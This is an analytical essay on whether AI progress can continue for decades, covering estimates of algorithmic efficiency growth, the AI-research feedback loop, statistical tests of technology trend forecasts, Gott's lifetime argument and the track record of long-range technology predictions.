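Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train this year, and better methods let a developer train an equally good one next year with a third as much. Efficiency has then tripled. If the developer also has four times as much compute next year, its new model will have an effective compute of 12×10^26 FLOP, which is the amount it would take to train an equally good model with this year's methods.

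In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly growth rates: 1.5-fold for cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold for higher spending and threefold for efficiency. Effective compute therefore grows 11.25-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold. If spending stopped growing, it would still grow 4.5-fold a year. On the slow path, where compute grows 1.36-fold a year, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year as long as efficiency kept tripling. It would double every six months, compared with every three months on the fast path.

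Efficiency can't keep tripling every year for forty years. The total gain would be about 10^19, so training a model as good as Grok 4 would take only around 40 million FLOP. The 1989 network that Karpathy rebuilt took 64 billion FLOP to train, and it could only read digits. Nobody knows where the limit is, but it must come well before a gain of 10^19.

### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year

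The usual figure of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023. Its lead author, Anson Ho, compares it with later estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. One comes from Epoch AI's 2025 paper on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the highest come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

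| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Epoch AI's paper on the ECI | Mostly pre-training | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI, median of the fitted lines | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16x | |
| MIRI, weighted mean of the lines | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60x | |
| MIRI, overall expectation | Catch-up, the following year | 20x | 2x to 200x |
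| Ho's best guess in 2026 | All training | 10x | 2x to 50x |

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. For each level of capability, the MIRI researcher found the models that had reached it with the least compute so far and drew a line through them. This measures catch-up, or how little compute later developers need to match an existing result. A later model can learn from the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and the count usually leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, but it doesn't by itself produce a model better than the best one available. The catch-up rate is therefore a poor guide to how fast the leading models will improve.

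Efficiency figures can also understate progress, because researchers can measure efficiency gains only for abilities that already exist. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports a 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition between 2012 and 2019, but says this may be a large underestimate. Older methods might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to reach a new ability, and the 44-fold figure doesn't count the advances that first made that ability feasible.

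The data are also thin. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, per year. Fitting a statistical model to many systems avoids such implausible estimates, but Ho assumed in his model that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. One critic estimates that correcting this assumption could make growth up to nine times slower. Ho will say only that efficiency improves "several times per year".

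### Where the gains come from

GPT-2 appeared in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, but Ho points out that the two designs don't look very different.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, searched for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's team had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They replaced newer parts of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

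They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and compared how loss fell as compute grew. Loss fell faster for the transformer, which needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss and a 29th to reach a lower one. If both curves continue to the compute levels of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, the switch to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data reduced it by another factor of 3.7. Measured in logarithms, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could explain. For a model trained with 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may be only 20-fold.

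These results conflict with some earlier ones. Hestness and colleagues had found that better architectures lowered the curve without making it steeper, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* left changes of slope out of its main model because they seemed negligible. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are also tiny, so the figures for 2023 rely on extrapolating the LSTM's curve by about five powers of ten. The researchers concede that tuning the LSTM more thoroughly might narrow the gap.

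Scale can't explain all of the progress either. Ho notes that capabilities had improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, though GPT-2 is now a small model.

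Better data may account for much of the rest. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest improved models as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Recipe and text together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, about half of Ho's original yearly estimate. Most of the newer collections are better selections from the same web pages, so this gain depends on a finite stock of text. Patel and Han also think the main value of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible, which small experiments can't show.

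If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of what looks like progress in methods comes from growth in compute. They calculate that transformers trained on rapidly growing compute would appear to gain about 63% a year in efficiency over LSTMs, even if nobody invented anything new. The same models would show no efficiency growth when compared with another transformer. If compute grows about fourfold a year, a 63% gain implies that the advantage over LSTMs rises roughly as compute to the power of 0.35. If compute grew only 1.36-fold a year, the apparent gain would fall to 11% a year.

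Slower growth in compute could also make new methods harder to find, because researchers usually test ideas on small models first. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that some improvements that depend on scale brought little benefit to small models or even made them worse. A company that can't afford large tests might therefore discard a method as important as the transformer.

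### Small recent models and large older ones

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that adding compute is becoming a less dependable way to improve models. She points to small recent models that outperform much larger old ones. These models show that parameter count is a poor guide to ability, but they are weaker evidence about compute, because a small model can use a lot of compute if its training run is very long. By the 6ND rule, the small LLaMA-3 model took about 7×10^23 FLOP to train. Gopher has 35 times as many parameters but took slightly less, about 6×10^23.

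It is better to compare models trained with the same amount of compute, as Ho does with GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller OpenAI model from 2025. The newer model does substantially better on MMLU, which suggests an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year. As Hooker says, better methods and data can replace a great deal of compute.

To show that more compute has stopped helping, someone would have to give the newer methods more of it and find little improvement. The experiments with LSTMs and transformers suggest the opposite, since transformers, the newer design, gained more from extra compute than LSTMs did.

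### Steady progress has needed ever more research

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), found that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research. Continuing to double the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Progress in chips was exponential for about forty years, but it depended on exponential growth in research effort.

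AI research has used up effort much faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and computing power about threefold. They conclude that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling annually. In the simplest model that fits those rates, efficiency is proportional to all the research effort ever spent. We can then work out what happens if effort stops growing:

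1. If effort has tripled every year until now, all past effort adds up to about 0.9 years' worth at the present level.
2. Forty more years at that level bring the total to 40.9 years' worth.
3. Efficiency therefore rises by 40.9/0.9, or about 45-fold, over the whole forty years.

At the recent rate, a 45-fold gain takes three and a half years. Companies can't keep tripling their staff for long, because a group of 1,000 people that tripled every year would outnumber the world's population within 15 years.

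### Can AI supply the research effort?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could replace the missing researchers. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI grows more than 500 times faster, or roughly 25-fold a year. At that rate, AI labour that starts at a thousandth of the human total would match that total in just over two years. Total research effort would then grow at about the pace of AI labour, and they expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

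Their estimate depends partly on training compute continuing to grow about 4.5-fold a year, which power and money can support for only a few more years. If AI did not become a good substitute for human researchers before that growth slowed, it would take over research more slowly.

The companies report large effects already. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company describes delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but adds that a system able to build its own successor does not exist yet and is "not inevitable". Cunningham and colleagues collect several of the companies' figures:

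- The number of lines of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models of 2025.
- Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive.
- In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

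Extra lines of code aren't necessarily useful, and people judge their own productivity badly. Joel Becker and colleagues found in 2025 that AI lowered the productivity of experienced programmers. The systems have improved since then, but a survey of technical workers that Becker published in 2026 still found only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in productivity, and those figures were also self-reported.

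### When would the feedback sustain itself?

Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can speed up without any growth in staff or compute if

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more research effort, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. They estimate r at 1, because efficiency and effort have grown equally fast. The second factor, e, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the ECI. The third, c, is how much the ECI rises as efficiency improves. They put c at 6.5, so a tenfold gain in efficiency raises the ECI by about 15 points.

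For the loop to sustain itself, those 15 points must make research at least ten times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point, so that the next tenfold gain can follow. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, the ECI score of Anthropic's models rose by 16 points. Even if productivity really rose fourfold in that time, the gain was only 9% per point. The product of the three factors is then about 0.56. A loop of that strength would still make efficiency grow roughly 2.3 times as fast as without AI's help, but progress would fade if the other inputs stopped growing.

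The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. If it has been growing tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, with research effort still tripling, r rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. The loop would then already sustain itself if the fourfold productivity gain were real. A twofold gain is 4% per point, which is below both thresholds. The answer could therefore change with the estimate of efficiency growth or of the productivity gain, and nobody has measured either well. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

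Research needs experiments as well as researchers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a hypothetical company where 30 AI systems replace each researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much labour but the same number of chips for testing ideas. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Data could be another bottleneck, although Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that it would slow progress without stopping it.

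AI research agents also seem to run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR gave an agent the task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares this to picking the low-hanging fruit. Agents do well where they can test ideas cheaply, such as finding better prompts, and worse in pre-training, where testing a change takes a long, expensive training run. The NanoGPT result comes from a single run, and better agents may find harder improvements.

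If most efficiency gains depend on scale, the loop is weaker than the formula implies. AI could then invent excellent algorithms that nobody has enough compute to use. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because compute was growing, and might look for different ones if that growth stopped. Because of scale dependence, Ho considers runaway progress less likely than he did before, but he doesn't rule it out.

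### Would a successor method continue the trend?

A new method could also replace large language models. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expects a successor to start where they stop working and to improve "at the same rate". His claim about the starting point is reasonable. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, which he attributes mostly to scaling up, but companies now own enormous clusters and could give a promising method plenty of compute almost at once.

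There is less reason to expect the same rate of progress. Transformers gained more from compute than LSTMs had, and reasoning models have improved more than twice as fast on the ECI as the models before them. These speedups favour the optimists even more than Alexander's claim does. But both happened while compute was growing several-fold a year. A method that arrived after that growth had slowed would have to make up for the slowdown by itself.

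The wait could also be long. Alexander uses Lindy's law to derive a 25% chance of an advance as large as the transformer within three years, and of one as large as deep learning within about five. The same formula gives a 25% chance that an advance like the transformer takes more than 27 years and one like deep learning more than 48. He expects the growing number of researchers to shorten these times. But he also says companies won't risk pursuing new methods while the present one still works. In that case, the alternatives will have had few large tests by the time companies need them, and choosing among them could take much longer than his "few months of confusion".

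### Forty years of progress in less than five

Strong feedback would not produce forty years of steady growth. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, with staff, compute and data held fixed, growth slows if the feedback loop's total strength is below one and speeds up if it is above one. Growth stays exponential at a constant rate only if the strength is exactly one, and nothing in the model keeps it there. Inputs that keep growing, as they did in semiconductors, explain decades of steady growth much more easily.

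If the speed of progress doubled every year, forty years of progress at today's rate would take less than five years. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow such growth long before it becomes infinite, giving an S-shaped curve. The acceleration could also end because AI improves only some of the necessary work. If training consists of two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts one of them to almost no compute, total efficiency only doubles. The second step then uses nearly all the compute, and progress stalls until someone improves it too.

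## Statistical studies of how far a technology trend can be extended

Nobody can check a forty-year forecast about AI until the 2060s, but researchers can test trend forecasts on the many other technologies that have also improved exponentially, some of them for decades. They can extend a technology's trend from a past date and compare the forecast with what happened.

### Testing forecasts against the past

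Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested cost forecasts for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar panels. They measured progress by inflation-adjusted unit cost, using series that covered 10 to 39 years. For each technology, they chose a past year, fitted a formula to the earlier data and forecast the cost in every later year, then repeated this for other starting years. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of its ratio to the actual cost, so a forecast of double the actual cost counted the same as a forecast of half.

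They compared six formulas. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year. In Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time the number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it.

The square root of the logarithmic forecast error grew steadily, typically by about 2.5% a year. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that solar electricity for homes would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error was a factor of two after 11 years and more than five after 21.

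Computing improved unusually fast in this data, but many other technologies also improved exponentially, at slower rates. An exponential trend in AI therefore needs no special explanation, and its exponential shape does not suggest that it will last longer than other trends.

Moore's law and Wright's law forecast almost equally well because production grew roughly exponentially in nearly every case. When total output doubles at regular intervals, the two laws predict the same thing. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law's forecast was badly wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

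The two laws would give different forecasts if production stopped growing. Suppose a factory has doubled its output every year, so its total output to date equals about two years' production at the present rate. If output then stays flat for forty years, that total rises to 42 years' worth, which is fewer than five doublings. Continued growth would have produced forty. Moore's law predicts the same fall in cost either way, but Wright's law predicts a reduction of a fixed percentage with each doubling, so flat output would bring only about a ninth as many reductions. AI spending can't keep growing at its present rate for much more than a decade, so this difference could matter a lot. The data provide little evidence about which law to trust, because annual production rarely fell much for any of the 62 technologies.

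### A random walk with a trend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, wanted to know how wrong a forecast is likely to be. They used a simple model of the logarithm of cost:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of cost in year t, and μ is its average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that gets cheaper. The last term, n(t), is a random shock with standard deviation σ. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift.

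The model is a random walk, so each year's costs start from wherever the previous year's ended, and every shock has a permanent effect. If costs instead followed a fixed straight line with noise around it, they would soon return to the line after a bad year.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and add τ times the average change over the last m years. This forecast can go wrong in two ways:

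1. *Future shocks.* Each year's shock has a variance of σ². The shocks are independent, so their variances add up to τσ² over τ years.
2. *A wrong estimate of the trend.* The average of m noisy yearly changes has a variance of σ²/m. The forecast multiplies that average by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². This adds τ²σ²/m.

The two errors are independent, because one comes from past shocks and the other from future shocks. The total variance is therefore

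σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Errors in the estimated trend and future surprises contribute equally to the forecast error when the forecast reaches as far into the future as the data reach into the past. Beyond that point, the contribution from errors in the estimated trend is larger.

Deep learning won the 2012 image-recognition contest 14 years ago, so m = 14 is a reasonable value for many trends in AI. For a five-year forecast, τ + τ²/m is 5 + 25/14, or about 6.8, and the standard deviation of the error is σ times the square root of this, or about 2.6σ. For a forty-year forecast, it is 40 + 1,600/14, or about 154, which gives a standard deviation of about 12.4σ. Nearly three-quarters of the variance in the forty-year forecast comes from not knowing the trend exactly.

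### Correlated shocks

The squared errors that Farmer and Lafond observed were about twice as large as predicted by this formula, which treats shocks as independent. Costs that fall unusually fast in one year tend to do so again in the next, so shocks cancel out less than independent shocks would.

The researchers therefore let each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. Setting θ = 0.63 matched the errors well. For m = 14, this value raises the standard deviation from 2.6σ to about 3.4σ after five years and from 12.4σ to about 16.8σ after forty. The exact value of θ is doubtful, because averaging separate estimates for the individual technologies gave only about 0.25.

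These errors are in the logarithm of cost, so raising e to the power of an error gives the factor by which the forecast is too high or too low. The table uses the values of σ that Farmer and Lafond measured for two technologies, and assumes that the forecaster has 14 years of data.

| | Solar modules (σ = 0.15) | Transistors (σ = 0.24) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years, independent shocks | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
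| 5 years, correlated shocks | 1.7 times | 2.3 times |
| 40 years, independent shocks | 6.4 times | 20 times |
| 40 years, correlated shocks | 12 times | 56 times |

These are errors of one standard deviation, so roughly one forecast in three would be further off than this.

A large forecast error matters less when a technology improves quickly. Transistors became about 40% cheaper each year, a rate that would make them 485 million times cheaper over forty years. If that forecast were 56 times too optimistic, they would still be almost 9 million times cheaper. Solar modules improved by only about 10% a year, which would make them 55 times cheaper over forty years, so an error of 12 times would leave them less than 5 times cheaper.

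The same calculation is possible for AI chips. If computation per dollar doubles every two years, it grows about a million-fold over forty years. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, and their fitted line gives σ of about 0.28 for this rate. With 14 years of data and correlated shocks, the error after forty years would be a factor of about 120. Computation would become between 9,000 and 120 million times cheaper, with about a one-in-three chance that the result falls outside that range. Under this model, it's much safer to predict that computation will become far cheaper than to predict how much cheaper.

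### How well has anyone tested the forty-year case?

Farmer and Lafond tested their model on 53 technologies. Each forecast used the six most recent years of data, and the main test covered 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the model predicted. Forecasts improved with more data, at least up to 16 yearly changes, which suggests that the trends were fairly stable. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias up to 11 years. At longer horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though data there were sparse.

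Only one of the 53 series is long enough to test a forecast forty years ahead. Such a test needs at least 46 years of data, including six years before the forecast. The series for the cost of milk in the United States covers 79 years, while the next longest, for magnesium and aluminium, cover 40. Farmer and Lafond also ran a check with horizons of up to 73 years, and it hardly changed their results, but every forecast beyond 34 years in that check was for milk. The cost of milk fell by about 2% a year, slowly enough to leave plenty of room for further improvement.

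The study is also about costs, whereas several of the fastest trends in AI are in quantities, such as the compute used in a training run or the number of chips in a cluster. Farmer and Lafond looked briefly at production figures and thought that quantities were more likely than costs to depart systematically from an exponential. The formula is therefore a better guide to the price of computation than to the size of training runs.

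Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods. They suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of 50 years or less.

### What a ceiling does to a trend

In the random-walk model, costs can keep falling by the same percentage forever, and past progress never makes further progress harder. This does not hold for a chip approaching the minimum energy required for an operation.

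The usual model of growth with a ceiling is the logistic curve. If y is the level of a technology and K is its ceiling, the curve follows

dy/dt = r × y × (1 − y/K)

The proportional growth rate is therefore r(1 − y/K). When y is tiny compared with K, growth is almost exactly exponential at rate r, as it would be without a ceiling. The proportional rate is 99% of r when y is at 1% of the ceiling, 90% at 10%, and 50% at 50%.

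The next table compares technologies that have all doubled about once a year until now but have very different ceilings.

| Ceiling, compared with today | Growth rate today, as a share of r | Reaches half its ceiling in | Level after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 99% | 6.6 years | 100 times |
| 10,000 times | 99.99% | 13.3 years | 10,000 times |
| 1 million times | 99.9999% | 19.9 years | 1 million times |
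| None | 100% | never | 1.1 trillion times |

After forty years, the curves differ by a factor of ten billion. Yet in the past record, however long, even the curve with the lowest ceiling stays within about 1% of a pure exponential. Real data are much noisier than that. For a technology that doubles every two years, with shocks of typical size, 14 years of data determine the growth rate only to within about 22%, so even a 10% slowdown would be undetectable.

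Trying to calculate the ceiling shows why the estimate is so unstable. A logistic curve through three equally spaced measurements a, b and c has its ceiling at

K = b(ab + bc − 2ac) / (b² − ac)

In a perfect exponential, b² equals ac, so the bottom of the fraction is zero. Early in a logistic curve it is close to zero, and a tiny change in any measurement has a huge effect on K. Suppose the first two measurements are 1 and 10:

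| Third measurement | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|
| 90 | 730 |
| 95 | 1,540 |
| 98 | 3,970 |
| 100 | none |
| 102 | no logistic curve fits |

An error of a few per cent in one number can therefore move the estimated ceiling from fifteen times the present level to infinity. More measurements from the early part of the curve help, but only to the extent that this part contains information about the ceiling. METR's decision not to fit a logistic curve to its time horizons makes sense for this reason.

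This weakens both forecasts of an early ceiling and forecasts of long continued growth. A ceiling in 2029 predicted by fitting a logistic curve to a few years of AI progress mostly reflects noise in the data, and a good exponential fit is not evidence that the ceiling is far away.

The ceiling has to be estimated from other evidence, such as the physics of chips. Forecasts also depend on whether growth slows as it nears the ceiling. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at about the time the exponential trend would have reached all of it. If the recent trend continued, conventional chips would reach their efficiency limit around 2040. On a logistic curve, they would be only halfway to the limit by then and would take another seven or eight years to reach 90% of it.

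### Long exponentials made of short curves

A technology can hit a ceiling without ending the trend if another technology takes over. Suppose a new generation arrives every six and a half years, and each follows a logistic curve with a ceiling ten times higher than the last. The total then grows tenfold every six and a half years, with small waves around an exponential trend, for as long as new generations keep arriving.

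For successive generations of a technology to sustain a long-run trend, each must improve faster than the trend in its early years. A new generation starts far below the old one and must overtake it before the old one has gone long without improving. If the new generation improved only at the average rate, it would overtake the old one too late, and the trend would pause.

Moore's law is the usual example of a trend that continued after individual methods reached their limits, and Scott Alexander expects the same of AI. The limits of a single method therefore do not by themselves show that AI progress will end.

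The trend's history is a weaker reason to expect forty more years. At one generation every six and a half years, that would require about six successful replacements in a row, and the history shows only that earlier ones arrived. If each has a 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all six do is 53%. At 80% each, it falls to 26%.

### Trends that survived

People tend to measure technologies that have done well. Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find suitable data, but they needed at least ten years of figures without a gap, so a technology that failed after four years could not qualify.

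Farmer and Lafond selected technologies more strictly. They started with 66 and removed 13 that had not clearly become cheaper, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they judged improvement over each whole series, including the years their forecasts were meant to predict. A technology that became cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten could have failed the test, and its bad forecasts would not have counted. Forecast errors for a technology that merely looks promising today are therefore probably larger than the ones they report.

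Nuclear power and solar cells show how differently the costs of new technologies can change. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and the first practical solar cells went into orbit in 1958. By 2013 solar modules had become about 2,330 times cheaper, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times more expensive. For several decades, experts' forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three.

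Selection can make trends look much more durable than they are. If 1,000 exponential trends each have a 5% chance of ending in any year, about 358 will be left after 20 years, each with an unbroken 20-year record. Only about 46 of those, or 13%, will last another 40 years, but someone who studied only the 358 might conclude that such trends are very reliable.

Survivorship bias also affects the choice of neural networks as a subject. People ask whether they will keep improving for another forty years because they have already improved so much. Few people ask this about the many methods from the 1980s that stopped improving, so comparing neural networks with other famous exponential trends is biased in their favour.

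### Gott's argument from present age

The physicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate how long something will last from its age alone, in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Copernicus showed that the Earth has no special place in the universe, and Gott assumes that we also don't observe things at a special time. The argument is short:

1. Something has lasted T years so far. If the present is a random moment in its lifetime, the fraction of the lifetime that has already passed is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1.
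2. The thing will last at least y more years if its whole lifetime is at least T + y. In that case, the fraction already passed is at most T/(T + y).
3. The probability of this is T/(T + y).

Alexander's estimates rely on a version of Lindy's law with the same formula, but Gott gives a reason for it. The table applies the formula to five versions of the claim about AI.

| What has to last | Start | Age in 2026 | Chance of 40 more years |
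|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1958 | 68 | 63% |
| Training by backpropagation | 1986 | 40 | 50% |
| The dominance of deep learning | 2012 | 14 | 26% |
| The transformer | 2017 | 9 | 18% |
| Fivefold yearly growth in training compute | 2020 | 6 | 13% |

All five describe the same field in the same year, yet the answer ranges from 13% to 63% depending on the reference class, the set of past cases to which we compare a new one. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a narrow claim should be less likely to hold than a broad one. But the start dates are also partly arbitrary. Dating deep learning to 1986 instead of 2012 almost doubles its estimated chance of lasting, even though we have learned nothing new about it.

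Gott usually gives a 95% interval for how much longer something will last, from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times that age. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) reports several tests of this rule. Of 44 plays and musicals open in New York on the day he published the rule, 40 had closed, all within their intervals. For 313 world leaders in power that day, the predictions were right for 295, wrong for 17 and undecided for one, a success rate of 94.55% among the decided cases.

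The intervals succeed partly because they are wide. In 1993 the Conservative Party had governed Britain for 14 years, as long as deep learning has now been dominant. Three scientists used Gott's rule to predict that the party would stay in power for between 4.3 months and 546 more years. It lost office less than four years later, so the prediction was correct, but it would also have been correct if the party had stayed in power until 2500.

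### Objections and replies

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott's reasoning holds only as long as we don't know the thing's age. About half of all dogs alive today are in the first half of their lives. It doesn't follow that a twelve-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 24. Once we know the age, the right probability is

S(T + y)/S(T)

where S(x) is the probability, judged beforehand, that a thing of this kind lasts longer than x years. Gott's formula follows only if S(x) is proportional to 1/x, so that half of the survivors disappear every time their age doubles. Dogs die off much faster than that in old age. The 5%-a-year trends described above follow a different rule again, since they have a 13% chance of forty more years at any age.

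Caves offered Gott a bet to make the point. He collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. For each one, he offered to bet $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age, and he gave Gott odds of two to one. Gott refused. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won $6,000.

Gott replies that his rule is for a random dog, and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. He expected his 95% intervals to be right for at least 22 of the 24 dogs. Caves accepts that the rule works for a whole sample chosen without regard to age, but he objects that Gott also uses it on single things whose age Gott knows, such as the human species or the spaceflight programme. The same objection applies equally to neural networks, since we know their age and have only one case to predict.

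However, Caves still thinks the formula is the best available when we can't identify a typical lifetime for the kind of thing in question. Gott's position is close to this, since he says he uses the formula because he doesn't know the typical lifetime, even if there is one.

Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend the central idea with an example about geysers. A visitor who knows nothing about geysers finds one that has been erupting for minutes and another that has been erupting for years. It seems sensible to expect the second to go on for longer. The philosopher Elliott Sober had objected that if we have no data on lifetimes, we should collect some instead of making predictions. Monton and Kierland agree that data are better, but reply that we sometimes have to judge before we have them. Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*,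 had called the argument self-refuting, but by 2005 Monton thought it mostly right in the absence of other information.

The condition about other information matters most for AI. We have a good deal of other information about the growth of inputs. The formula gives fivefold yearly growth in training compute a 13% chance of lasting forty more years, but the energy this would take makes the real chance far lower. Nobody has found a comparable limit on how long the current method of building AI will stay in use, and we don't know how long such methods typically last. The formula is a more reasonable starting point for that question, although the answer still depends on the start date.

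Gott also declines to use his rule at weddings, because guests come to see the marriage begin and so don't observe it at a random time. The same doubt applies to forecasts made during a boom. People may be asking about neural networks now because growth is unusually fast, and the formula can't be used to determine whether such growth comes near the start of a technology's life or near its peak.

Records of similar cases can narrow an estimate made with Gott's rule. When Gott published the rule, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days. The rule predicted that he would stay in office for another 3 to 4,953 days. Using the terms of earlier presidents narrowed this range to 72 to 4,295 days, and adding the two-term limit narrowed it to 226 to 2,796 days. Clinton left office after 2,795 more days. A similar estimate for neural networks would need a record of how long other leading technologies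 kept improving, including now-forgotten ones.

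## How long-range predictions about other technologies turned out

No complete record of long-range technology predictions exists, but old lists of predictions are a partial substitute. The technologies on these lists were chosen before anyone knew the outcome, so the lists contain failures as well as successes. Several researchers have counted how many predictions on such lists came true.

### Five scored collections

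The most famous list of long-range technology predictions is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. It names 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright had eight experts grade these predictions for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed predictions from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked forecasts from 16 reports by organisations such as NASA, the United Nations and the Club of Rome.

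The other two collections cover predictions by individuals. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, asked Arb Research to score non-fiction predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and reported the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). The programmer and blogger Dan Luu graded several well-known futurists, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

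| Scored by | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 | Judges' average grade was "okay" or better | about 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20–30 | A working system existed anywhere, with partial credit | 76% |
| Mullins | 260 events and quantities | over 20 | It happened close to the predicted date | 36% |
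| Arb Research | 389 by three writers | 30 or more | Scorers judged it correct, ambiguous cases left out | 44% |
| Luu | Kurzweil's, from a Wikipedia list | various | Luu judged it correct | 7% |

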